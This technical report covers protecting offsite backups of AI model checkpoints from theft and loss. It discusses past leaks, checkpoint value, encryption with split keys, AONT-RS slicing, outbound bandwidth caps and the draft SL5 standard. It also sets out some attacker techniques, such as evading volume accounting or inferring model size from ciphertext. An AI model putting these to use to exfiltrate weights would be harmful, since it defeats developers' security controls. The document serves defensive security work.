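Some of RAND's examples of insecure extra copies were not intended as backups. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street with unencrypted, confidential security plans on it. Neither organisation had enforced a rule that such data must stay on protected servers. For model weights, such a rule is an SL2 measure.

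Uber kept database backups outside its main production systems, with weaker protection than the live database. In 2016 attackers found an access key that Uber had left in its program code and used it to download unencrypted backup files with data on 57 million passengers and drivers.

In 2023 researchers discovered that a link Microsoft's AI researchers had created to share files also exposed 38 TB of confidential data, because its permissions were too broad. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys. That is more than twice the size of the largest MLPerf checkpoint, so size alone does not prevent this kind of mistake.

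Storage media can also leak data after they are retired. The American bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of old servers and hard drives. The movers sold thousands of the devices, and some ended up in an online auction with customers' data still on them. In 2022 Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty. An AI developer that retires a vault's disks should witness their destruction, because encryption protects the data only while the keys stay secret.

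These cases show that organisations with large security budgets lose control of secondary copies through ordinary negligence. They are not a guide to how often criminals would look for checkpoints, because databases of personal details are easier to sell than a half-trained model.

### Leaks of model weights

The known leaks of model weights also involved extra copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

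In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the developer had given outsiders readable copies and relied on them not to share the copies.

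These two leaks provide little evidence of how well a locked vault would hold up against a determined thief. The shortage of public cases is not very reassuring, because national-security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What each kind of checkpoint is worth to a thief

The finished weights are the most useful part to a thief. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who did not know the model's architecture might be able to infer it from the weights. At 4 bits per weight, the largest MLPerf model would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight 80 GB accelerators, so many groups that could never train such a model could run it.

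The optimizer state adds less than its size suggests. It matters to a thief who wants to continue the original training run, and that thief also needs a large cluster, training data and suitable code. Even then, it may be possible to manage without the state. Large language models commonly use $\beta_2 = 0.95$ in Adam's formula, so the average of squared gradients mostly reflects the last

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta_2} = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20$$

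training steps or so. A thief with only the weights could probably rebuild both averages by running a few hundred careful steps with a reduced learning rate. Removing the optimizer state from an offsite copy would therefore probably not stop a well-equipped thief from continuing the run.

The small bookkeeping files may be more valuable to a rival developer than the optimizer state, because they contain part of the training recipe, which the rival could use for its own models. The checkpoint's owner can encrypt these files under a separate key with almost no overhead.

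How far training has progressed matters more. In the earlier example of a 100-day run costing $1 billion, a checkpoint from day 80 saves the thief about $800 million of computing, and one from day 5 saves only $50 million. Another way to measure the value is to ask how far behind the finished model the thief would be. If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold each year, a checkpoint from a fraction $f$ of the way through the run is behind by roughly

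$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln 4}$$

A checkpoint from halfway through training is then about six months behind the finished model, and one from a tenth of the way through is about 20 months behind. The formula assumes that a model's quality depends only on the computing used to train it. This overstates the quality of early checkpoints, because a very large model that has seen little text usually performs worse than a smaller model trained with the same amount of computing. Mid-run checkpoints also lack the final stage of training, in which the developer lowers the learning rate and the model's error usually drops noticeably. A thief with a computing cluster could run a shortened version of that stage.

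Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions, solve harder problems and refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint saved between the phases has no trained refusals for a thief to remove, but it also lacks many of the skills that make the final model useful, and often continues a text instead of answering a question. A thief who wants a capable assistant would normally prefer the final model, because removing its refusals takes far less work than reproducing the later training. A checkpoint saved after most of the skills training but before the safety training would give a thief most of those skills with no trained refusals to remove, so a developer should guard it as closely as the final model.

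### How many copies already exist?

A developer that offers a model to the public already has many copies of its weights. Every data centre that serves the model needs one, and the weights must be readable in the machines' memory while the model runs. These machines constantly answer requests from strangers, and engineers need access to maintain them. RAND lists five environments where a developer may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service and installations run by other organisations. An encrypted vault that connects to a network once a week seems a less attractive target than the machines that serve the public.

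A well-run vault is not much of a worry if it holds a model that is already deployed. If 20 data centres serve the model, the vault is only the twenty-first location. The vault also matters less for recovery by then, because the weights at any serving site away from the training cluster would survive the cluster's destruction. But it would still be the only place outside the cluster with the optimizer state.

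The argument is weaker for a model still in training, because the many copies of the model now in public use do not make the new one any easier to steal. If the new weights exist only at the training site, a vault doubles the number of places that hold them. The vault would also receive the checkpoints from late in the run, which are the most valuable, months before any serving site did.

A thief will choose the easiest location to steal from, so the number of locations can be a misleading measure of risk. A badly protected vault makes theft much easier even when 20 well-protected sites already hold the model. A vault that has strict controls and stores no decryption keys may add little risk, even if it is only the second location.

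Some training runs already keep copies of the model in more than one building, even without a vault. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Groups of processors each held a complete copy of the model and worked on different text. When hardware failed, the run could recover from a surviving copy in another group's memory. Whether these count as offsite copies depends on how far apart the buildings are and whether an intruder could delete all the copies through the same accounts. Adding a vault to such a run would raise the theft risk by less than adding one to a single-site run, because the model is already stored in several places.

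Outsiders have little information about how many copies a developer keeps. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that in October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The statement does not give the number of copies or the buildings that hold them, and it does not mention backups. Cloud companies list the regions where customers can use particular models. These lists give a rough idea of where released weights may be, but no information about vaults or unfinished checkpoints.

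Developers have good reason to keep a vault's address secret. The number of copies is less sensitive, and an independent auditor could check it against the developer's inventory without publishing where the copies are.

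## What does encrypting a backup protect, and what happens to the keys?

A vault can store a checkpoint without being able to read it if the training site encrypts the files first and keeps the key elsewhere. A control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH CP-9(8)*, calls for cryptography that prevents unauthorised disclosure and modification of backups. The control doesn't specify where to keep the keys, which is the harder part.

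### Encrypting a checkpoint before it leaves

The usual method uses two layers of keys:

1. The training site generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, for this checkpoint only.
2. Its machines encrypt the checkpoint with the data key. The usual cipher is AES-256, a US government standard, in a mode called GCM that also produces a short authentication tag for each piece of data. If anyone changes a bit of the encrypted data (the ciphertext), the tag no longer matches.
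3. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that erases its contents if someone forces it open, encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves the device unprotected. Engineers call this wrapping the key.
4. The machines erase the unwrapped data key and send the ciphertext to the vault.

GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, so the largest MLPerf checkpoint (16.6 TB) must be split into at least 242 pieces. Each piece needs a number, called a nonce, that the software never reuses with the same key. If two pieces shared a nonce, a thief could learn how their contents differ and forge tags. If every checkpoint gets a new data key, the software can count nonces up from zero for each one.

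Encryption takes little time. A processor core with built-in AES instructions can plausibly encrypt 3 GB per second. At that speed, one core would need about an hour and a half for the whole checkpoint, and a training cluster has thousands of cores.

A similar design already exists for finished models. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each array of weights with its own data key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The names and shapes of the arrays stay readable so that ordinary software can load parts of the model, and a signature prevents tampering. An offsite copy should hide the names and shapes too, because they reveal the model's architecture and the vault never needs to load anything. Zhu and colleagues assume that the server holding the master key is trustworthy and do not cover how to protect it.

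### What encryption stops, and what it doesn't

A thief who takes an encrypted tape gets 16.6 TB of data that looks like noise. A dishonest storage operator cannot read the checkpoint either, or alter it without the developer noticing on restore, but can still delete it or refuse to return it. The operator can also see the file's size, which encryption barely changes. Dividing that size in bytes by 12 or 14 gives a fair estimate of the number of parameters. Padding every upload to the same round size would hide the checkpoint's true size.

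Encrypting the backup doesn't prevent theft at the training site, where the weights are readable while the accelerators use them. It also doesn't help once a thief has the key. The weights become readable again when the developer decrypts them at the recovery site, possibly on machines it rented in a hurry.

Confidential computing can reduce the exposure on those machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes it as adding to encryption in storage and in transit by protecting data while a processor is using it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the processor uses keys fused into the hardware to encrypt everything that leaves the chip, and isolates the model from other software on the machine. The processor can also prove to a remote user that it is genuine and runs the expected code. A developer could require this proof before sending the data key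 to a rented cluster.

The protection is incomplete on current hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, notes that the memory isolation of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the host processor and that vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. The owner of a rented building has physical access to the machines in it, so the developer still has to trust the owner or guard the machines.

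### The key has the same problem as the checkpoint

If the only master key is in a device at the training site, a fire that destroys the device would make every offsite copy unreadable. The developer therefore needs a copy of the key elsewhere, which makes losing the key less likely but gives a thief another place to steal it. Resch and Plank (2011) raised this difficulty with ordinary encryption in *AONT-RS*, a paper on secure storage.

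A key is much easier to protect than a checkpoint, though. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and fits on a smart card or a sheet of paper. The developer can put it in a safe or give it to a lawyer, which would be hard to do with a 16.6 TB checkpoint every day. A thief also needs both the key and the ciphertext, which adds protection as long as they are stored separately and, unlike at LastPass, no one person has access to both.

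Even large technology companies lose control of keys. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board found that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

### Splitting a key between custodians

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into $n$ shares so that any $k$ of them are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than $k$ reveal nothing. When $k = 3$, the method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through two.

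Suppose the secret is 6 and the developer wants five custodians, any three of whom can recover it. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 17. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the polynomial

$$f(x) = 6 + 3x + 5x^2 \pmod{17}$$

The secret is $f(0)$. The five custodians receive $f(1)$ to $f(5)$, which are 14, 15, 9, 13 and 10. The first three can recover the secret with

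$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 42 - 45 + 9 = 6$$

Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. If custodians 1 and 2 collude, they can work out from the same formula only that the secret equals the third share minus 3, modulo 17. They don't know the third share, so all 17 possible secrets remain equally likely. A real key is split the same way, using numbers of about 256 bits, and each share is about as long as the key.

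The table compares this 3-of-5 scheme with keeping whole copies of the key. It assumes that each holder has a 1 in 50 chance per year of losing what they hold and a 1 in 100 chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One whole copy | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Three whole copies | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 34 |
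| Five shares, any three rebuild the key | about 1 in 13,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Keeping extra whole copies of the key reduces the risk of losing it but increases the risk of theft. A 3-of-5 scheme, which splits the key among five custodians so that any three can recover it, makes both risks far smaller than a single copy does. Real custodians are not fully independent, since the same fire, employer or blackmailer could reach several of them. At most two of the five should live or work near the training site, and no manager should be able to order three of them to hand over their shares.

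When a key is split among several people, the number of parts needed for decryption also has to be low enough to allow for mistakes. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to discard the result of its own election because decryption required all three trustees' parts of the key, and one trustee had irretrievably lost his. For the repeat election, any two of the three parts were enough.

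ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has long used similar arrangements for the key that secures the top of the naming system. It keeps the key in hardware modules at two sites on opposite sides of the United States. If all the modules failed, five of seven custodians from around the world could together unlock a backup. In February 2020 a safe at one site would not open, which delayed a routine signing ceremony by several days. A checkpoint vault could face a similar delay, so recovery time includes the time needed to gather custodians and open safes.

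Shamir's scheme protects the key only while it is split. The machine that creates the shares and the machine that rebuilds the key both hold the whole key, so both should be isolated devices that erase it afterwards. A custodian could also hand in a false share, which would produce a wrong key. The authentication tags would expose this, and with five shares the developer could try other combinations of three.

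When a custodian leaves, the others can issue new shares of the same key. They add a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, so the key stays the same but old shares can't be combined with new ones. Three old shares would still recover the key, so the remaining custodians have to destroy their old ones.

Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt data and a different one to decrypt it, so a developer can encrypt daily backups without assembling three custodians each time. The training site encrypts each data key with the public key, and the custodians hold shares of the private key. The site can add copies to the vault but cannot decrypt them later. An intruder could replace the public key with another, after which the developer could not open any new backup. A restore test or a regular check of the public key against the custodians' copy would reveal the substitution.

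### Retiring a copy by destroying its key

A developer can retire a copy in immutable storage by destroying its keys. NIST's guidelines for clearing storage media (SP 800-88, revised in September 2025) call this cryptographic erase. Without the data key, the ciphertext is useless, even to someone who copied it years ago.

A developer who wants to be able to make a single checkpoint unreadable by destroying its key has to plan for this before the first upload. Backup software often stores the wrapped data key in the same file as the ciphertext, and immutable storage then prevents the deletion of either. The developer could then make that checkpoint unreadable only by destroying the master key, which would also make every other checkpoint under that key unreadable. Using a separate master key for each week's copies would limit the loss to that week's checkpoints. Another solution is to keep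 the wrapped data keys in a small separate store that permits deletion, and to back up that store carefully, because losing it has the same effect as losing the vault.

Destroying a key fails if:

- another copy of it survives, for example in a backup of the hardware module or in an old memory dump;
- three of the five custodians still have their shares;
- a thief already has the key, or already has the decrypted checkpoint;
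- someone left a readable copy on a test machine after a restore;
- someone later breaks the cipher or the wrapping.

Watching a device erase a key does not prove to an auditor that no copy exists elsewhere. That is easier to prove if the key has never left hardware modules and every export was logged.

An attacker who wants to end a training run could also destroy the keys, and immutable storage would not prevent this. Deleting a key should therefore require approval from several people and a waiting period. Amazon's key-management service, for example, imposes a wait of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. This delay also prevents a developer from retiring a compromised copy immediately by deleting its key, although the developer can disable the key for normal use at once.

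### Ciphertext stolen now and decrypted later

A thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint can keep it in case the key leaks or a quantum computer becomes able to break today's encryption. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Re-encrypting the backup would not protect the stolen copy, which would still have the old encryption.

Quantum computers threaten the public-key encryption used to wrap data keys much more than the AES-256 encryption of the data itself. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer derive the private key from the public one in RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which many systems still use for wrapping. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum attack on AES-256, would still need about $2^{128}$ steps, mostly one after another, which no plausible machine could do. If a thief has both the ciphertext and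 a data key wrapped with RSA, the wrapping is therefore the weak point.

In August 2024, NIST published FIPS 203, a replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve methods of establishing keys. It defines ML-KEM, a public-key method for establishing a shared secret. The training site can use that secret to wrap the data key. No known quantum attack breaks ML-KEM. In March 2025, NIST chose a second method, HQC, as a fallback based on different mathematics. NIST's draft transition plan, IR 8547, would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve methods in federal standards after 2035. AES-256, specified in FIPS 197, does not need to be replaced.

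A developer can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method so that a thief has to break both. It can also avoid public-key encryption by wrapping the data keys with AES under a master key delivered by hand. Storing the wrapped keys outside the vault helps too, because a thief who steals only from the vault gets only AES ciphertext. If the developer sends an unencrypted checkpoint and relies on the connection's encryption, the checkpoint is also exposed to attacks on public-key encryption, because an eavesdropper can record the key exchange along with the traffic.

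Nobody has proved that AES is secure. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) points out that confidence in it rests on two decades of failed attempts to break it, and that older methods once considered safe, such as the DES cipher, were later broken. The paper is concerned with archives that must stay secret for a human lifetime or longer. Re-encrypting one such archive, which holds 80 petabytes, would take more than six months for the reading alone.

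A checkpoint vault is better off on both counts. Four LTO-9 tape drives could read a vault with 250 TB of checkpoints in about two days. The contents also lose value quickly. If the computing power used to train leading models kept growing fourfold a year, a ten-year-old checkpoint would come from a model trained with about a millionth of the computing power of the newest ones. Such growth may not last that long, and an old checkpoint could still reveal private training data or details of the developer's methods. But during the few years when a stolen model is most useful, a thief seems much more likely to decrypt it with a leaked key than by breaking the cipher.

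### Splitting the checkpoint itself

Threshold schemes can also divide the data, so that no single vault holds a complete copy even in encrypted form. *Survivable information storage systems* (Wylie, Bigrigg and colleagues, 2000) describes PASIS, a Carnegie Mellon University design that aimed to keep data available, intact and secret even after attackers took over some of the storage servers. The paper defines each way of dividing data by three numbers: the total number of parts, the number needed to rebuild the data, and the number below which the parts reveal nothing. With ordinary copying, one part is enough to rebuild the data and reveals all of it.

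Ganger, Khosla and colleagues, in *Survivable storage systems*, separate problems with the servers from problems with the users' own machines and accounts. Threshold schemes, which split data among servers, address the server problems. For an AI developer, splitting a checkpoint protects it in the vaults but not at the training site, where a thief can take it before the software divides it. A 2001 report from the PASIS project, *Selecting the right data distribution scheme for a survivable storage system*, compared schemes on speed, availability and security and concluded that none was best for every system.

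Applying Shamir's scheme to the checkpoint itself would give the strongest secrecy. *POTSHARDS* describes a system that does this without encryption and stores the shares in separately managed archives. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief who steals two shares learns nothing from them, however powerful the thief's computer is. But each share is as large as the original, so five shares of an 18 TB checkpoint take 90 TB. The developer also needs 36 TB of truly random numbers for every such checkpoint. If the developer instead generates these numbers from a short random seed, secrecy depends on the generator, much as encryption depends on a cipher.

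AONT-RS, which the storage company Cleversafe developed in 2007, gives up some of that certainty to save space. It is named for its two stages, an all-or-nothing transform and Reed-Solomon coding.

In the first stage, the software adds a known value to the end of the data, picks a random key and encrypts everything. It then computes a hash of the whole ciphertext, combines the hash with the key, and attaches the result:

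$$d = K \oplus h(C)$$

Here $K$ is the key, $C$ the ciphertext, $h$ the hash function, and $\oplus$ a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 where two bits differ. Anyone with all of $C$ can compute its hash, recover $K = d \oplus h(C)$ and decrypt the data, but if even a small part of $C$ is missing, they cannot compute the hash and so cannot get the key. After decryption, the software checks for the known value to confirm that nothing has changed.

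In the second stage, the software cuts this package into $k$ equal slices and calculates $n-k$ extra slices that it can use to rebuild missing ones. For 3-of-5, that means three slices of 6 TB and two extra ones of the same size. Each slice goes to a different site. The developer can still recover the checkpoint after losing any two sites, and a thief who steals the slices from any two cannot read the model.

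| 18 TB checkpoint, five sites, any three needed | Shamir's scheme | AONT-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Data at each site | 18 TB | 6 TB |
| Data in all | 90 TB | about 30 TB |
| Time to send, at 7.5 Gb/s | 27 hours | 9 hours |
| Data to fetch for a restore | 54 TB | 18 TB |
| Time to fetch it, at 7.5 Gb/s | 16 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Secrecy against a thief with two shares or slices | Does not depend on computing power | Depends on the cipher and hash function |

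The times assume that the training site and the recovery cluster each have one 10 Gb/s link running at three quarters of its nominal speed. Such a link would be too slow for daily copies under Shamir's scheme. Restoring with AONT-RS requires no more data than restoring an ordinary copy, but three vaults have to respond, and the slowest of them determines the restore time.

Companies have used AONT-RS on a large scale. Resch and Plank describe a museum archive of radio and television programmes that split its data into 16 slices across eight sites and could rebuild it from any ten slices. It used 64 TB of disk space to store 40 TB of data. If each site held two slices, the archive would survive the loss of three sites, and a thief would have to steal the slices from five. IBM later acquired Cleversafe and its system.

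On Cleversafe's hardware at the time, the more secure version wrote about 71 MB per second, a third of the speed of slicing without encryption, and the processor was the bottleneck. At that rate, an 18 TB checkpoint would take almost three days. Processing speed would probably not limit a developer today, because current processors have instructions that speed up both encryption and hashing, and a cluster can process many parts of the checkpoint in parallel.

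Smith and colleagues note that if someone breaks the cipher or hash function used in AONT-RS, even one slice could reveal data. In the 3-of-5 example, each of the first three slices contains a third of the ciphertext. In *Revisiting and Extending the AONT-RS scheme* (2016), Chen, Laing and Martin found two ways the scheme leaks information when the encrypted data is very small. They fixed the leaks, proved the revised scheme secure under a standard idealised model of the hash function, and added a version that tolerates a limited number of false slices. A checkpoint contains tiny step counters as well as enormous arrays, so the developer should pack all the files together before splitting them.

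Shamir's advantage over AONT-RS is also smaller in practice than in theory. If the shares travel over ordinary encrypted links, a thief who records three of the transfers and later breaks that encryption can rebuild the checkpoint. A thief could also collect three shares by robbing one vault after another. Renewing the shares would make the stolen ones obsolete, but every site would have to send new data to every other, which for five shares of 18 TB means 360 TB of traffic. Renewing five shares of a 32-byte key takes 640 bytes. For checkpoints, it is simpler to delete each checkpoint's shares soon, since a share from Monday's checkpoint doesn't combine with one from Tuesday's.

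With AONT-RS, the developer has no key to lose, but a thief who gets slices from three vaults can rebuild the model without bribing a custodian or breaking into a hardware module. The developer also has no key to destroy, so it cannot retire a compromised copy while immutable storage at three or more sites still prevents deletion of the slices. If all five vaults belong to one cloud account, one intruder with permission to read them can take every slice.

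Hugo Krawczyk's 1993 paper *Secret Sharing Made Short* describes a scheme that avoids both drawbacks. The software encrypts the checkpoint with a random key, splits the ciphertext into five slices, any three of which can rebuild it, and divides only the key with Shamir's scheme. The total is again about 30 TB. If the developer gives the key shares to custodians who have no access to the vaults, a thief has to rob three vaults and also corrupt three custodians. Three custodians can also make the stored checkpoint unreadable by destroying their shares, as long as nobody kept the original key.

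By comparison, three complete encrypted copies with a 3-of-5 key would take 54 TB and also survive the loss of any two vaults. A thief would need to break into only one vault but would still need key shares from three custodians. Slicing the ciphertext saves storage and adds a second barrier to theft, but it requires five sites instead of three, and every restore depends on three of them.

No AI developer appears to have described splitting its checkpoints between sites in this way. Supercomputing software has long used similar codes to spread checkpoints over the machines of a single cluster, but only to survive hardware failures. Checkpoints could also be split between sites, since the software treats them like any other large file. A developer would have to build and test this arrangement itself, whereas ordinary encryption with a split key uses products already on the market.

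## Can checkpoints leave a site whose outbound traffic is capped to prevent theft?

Encryption and split keys protect a checkpoint after it has left the training site, but a developer worried about theft from the site itself may not want anything that large to leave. An outbound bandwidth cap limits how fast data can flow out of the area where the weights are readable. It relies on the text a model produces being much smaller than the weights, which take up terabytes for a large model. A low enough limit lets the text through but makes copying out the weights take months or years.

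### How low the cap has to be

If the weights take up $W$ bytes and the developer wants their removal to take at least a time $T$, the cap in bits per second is

$$R = \frac{8W}{T}$$

A model with a trillion parameters has 2 TB of 16-bit weights. For the weights to take a year to leave the site, outbound traffic must be capped at about 0.5 megabits per second (Mb/s), some 20,000 times slower than a 10 Gb/s link. That cap still allows about 10,000 words of plain text per second, more than enough for a team of researchers reading the model's answers.

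A popular public service needs far more outbound bandwidth. Sending answers to 100,000 people at once, at 40 words a second each, takes about 190 Mb/s, and a cap at that level would let the 2 TB out in less than a day. Caps therefore suit training sites and internal research better than sites that serve the public.

The cap has to cover the combined traffic on all links out of the site. An intruder with administrator rights can raise a cap set in software, so a strict cap needs hardware that nobody can reconfigure over the network. Incoming data doesn't need a cap, so training data can still arrive at full speed.

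Some developers may want the cap only to slow a thief until the security team notices, which can take months. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, spies went undetected for a median of 122 days. A cap meant to work even if nobody notices has to delay the theft for as long as the model is worth stealing. A thief who compresses the weights can get them out sooner under any cap, so the developer should leave a wide margin.

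Volume accounting makes a cap more effective. The security team compares the amount of data leaving the site with the amount the model's recorded outputs should take up. If those outputs use four fifths of the cap, a thief can use only the remaining fifth without displacing them, so a theft that would take one year at the full cap takes five.

### Why a checkpoint does not fit under the same cap

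At 14 bytes per parameter, the matching checkpoint is 14 TB, seven times as large as the weights. It therefore takes seven times as long to leave:

| Cap | Time for 2 TB of weights to leave | Time for the 14 TB checkpoint to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 185 Mb/s | 1 day | 1 week |
| 26 Mb/s | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| 6.2 Mb/s | 30 days | 7 months |
| 0.5 Mb/s | 1 year | 7 years |

No single cap on outbound traffic can let the backups through and also prevent theft of the weights. If the cap is low enough that stealing the weights would take more than about two weeks, a 100-day training run will end before its first checkpoint reaches the offsite vault. Sending a checkpoint every day would require 1.3 Gb/s, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights out in under three and a half hours.

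Shrinking the backup does not resolve the conflict with the traffic cap, because even the smallest copy that allows training to resume contains the weights, so it takes at least as long to send offsite as the weights alone.

A 0.5 Mb/s cap allows about 5.5 GB a day, enough for code, configuration files, logs and the signed lists of hashes that a vault uses to check its copies. If the training data is also stored elsewhere, these files would let a developer repeat a lost run from the beginning.

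But a thief could take the same small files. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect a secret that small.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues make a cap on outbound traffic central to their standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) by the SL5 Task Force. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, data centres, chip makers and government. The task force wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working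 for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network are weight enclaves, isolated zones for all the systems that need direct access to the weights. Several rules affect backups:

- hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave;
- each enclave occupies a single facility;
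- no network link may connect two enclaves directly;
- transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft gives no figure for the cap, which each developer would set according to the model's size and the expected attackers. Its suggestions for saving bandwidth include removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, and sending out only the outline of an experiment so that less capable models outside can work out the details.

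Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange their results once a day on physical media. If a courier service could do that, it could also carry a daily checkpoint to a vault.

The paper leaves open whether a long-distance link can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. It includes a request for evidence, and the requirements may change in response.

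The draft lists availability as an objective, alongside confidentiality and integrity. It groups its measures under ten categories from NIST's security catalogue, but leaves out contingency planning, the category that includes backups. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and most controls in existing high-security standards would still apply, so the omission doesn't mean developers can do without backups.

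The complete version is due to build on several of those standards, including FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. FedRAMP High already requires a separate storage site for backups. A developer that followed both would have to keep an offsite copy and cap outbound traffic, and under the current draft it would have to move the checkpoint on physical media.

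### Three ways to handle the conflict

A developer with a strict cap can exempt one link for backups, send the checkpoints by courier, or keep every copy at the training site. For a 14 TB checkpoint, they compare as follows:

| Method | Age of the newest usable copy when the site is lost | New route for a thief | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt 10 Gb/s link, daily copies | 4 to 28 hours | Misusing or tapping the fast link | Two encryptors from different suppliers, one fixed destination, volume accounting |
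| Courier, weekly copies | 1 to 8 days | Stealing, swapping or copying the drives | Encryption before departure, two-person custody, a count of drives and bytes |
| No offsite copy | No copy survives | None | Separate storage rooms and immutable storage on site |

The table assumes that the link runs at three quarters of its nominal speed and that a courier delivery takes 24 hours from snapshot to vault.

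### An exempt link

A link exempt from the cap gives the most recent offsite copies, but it could also carry the 2 TB of weights out in 36 minutes. The cap doesn't protect against anyone who can misuse that link, so stopping them depends on controlling what goes through it.

Two network encryptors in series should encrypt all traffic on the link, in addition to the checkpoint's own encryption. If they come from different suppliers, a flaw or backdoor in one leaves the other's encryption intact. Thiergart and colleagues require this arrangement for the links they allow between facilities outside the enclaves, and require both devices to meet a US government standard.

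The link should lead only to the vault, and staff should connect it only during transfers. Checkpoints from the same run are nearly identical in size, so an extra 2 TB would stand out in the records of outbound volume. An intruder could evade this check by sending other data of the same size in place of a checkpoint. Checking the signed hashes at the vault would reveal the substitution, unless the intruder also controlled the vault.

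The encryptors also make the link less reliable, because a secure encryptor stops all traffic when it fails, and a fault in either one therefore halts copying. The draft standard lists backup arrangements for these devices as an open question. It also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for any enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. Such conduits are practical between neighbouring buildings, but hardly practical over the hundreds of kilometres that may separate a site from its vault.

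### A courier with encrypted drives

A 14 TB checkpoint fits on one LTO-9 tape or a few flash drives. Flash drives writing at a combined 5 GB per second would record it in about 47 minutes, leaving most of a 24-hour delivery for travel and checking. Delivering 14 TB in 24 hours averages 1.3 Gb/s, which is faster than a 1 Gb/s line.

With weekly deliveries, a site loss would destroy four and a half days of work on average, or about $45 million in the earlier example of a 100-day run costing $1 billion. Daily deliveries would reduce the average loss to one and a half days, or about $15 million, and daily copies over the exempt link would reduce it to about $7 million.

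Sites are rarely lost, so these differences are much smaller in expectation. If a site is lost once every 50 years on average, the link lowers the expected loss over the whole run by about $210,000 compared with a weekly courier, and by about $45,000 compared with a daily one. Those savings are a weak reason to open a fast route out of a site that holds a billion-dollar model.

Writing encrypted drives is riskier than transporting them, because the weights are readable where the drives are written. Drives that hold 16 TB in total have 2 TB left after the checkpoint, which is enough for an unencrypted copy of the weights. The machine that writes the drives should therefore encrypt everything it records, and a second person should compare the number of bytes written with the checkpoint's known size.

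The draft standard already requires two people with its highest clearance to be present in secure areas at all times. It also requires two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. A developer could extend the two-person rule to transport by having two people accompany the sealed drives. The training site should not reuse returned drives, because they could introduce malware.

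Couriers need open roads or airports, which a war may close. Restoring a run also requires another delivery, but an extra day matters little if finding a replacement cluster takes 40 days.

Under the SL5 rules, the replacement cluster would have to be in a weight enclave, with vetted staff, shielded equipment racks and a specially constructed building. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers have to plan such facilities years in advance. Without a second enclave, a developer could have a day-old checkpoint but no approved place to use it.

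### No offsite copy

Keeping every checkpoint at the training site gives thieves no additional route to steal them, but losing the site would then mean losing all of the run's progress. Halfway through the same $1 billion run, $500 million of work would be lost.

Going without offsite copies can be reasonable early in a run, when there is little progress to lose. It is hard to justify later if the developer expects sabotage. In her talk, Thiergart argued that rival countries would have strong reasons to sabotage each other once AI systems were doing much of the research on their successors. A developer set back at that point might never catch up, though she did not know whether that would take a delay of days, weeks or months.

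That argument is speculative, but if it is right, lost training time could cost far more than the computing. A developer that takes the risk seriously has good reason to pay for a courier service.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic announced outbound bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other measures.

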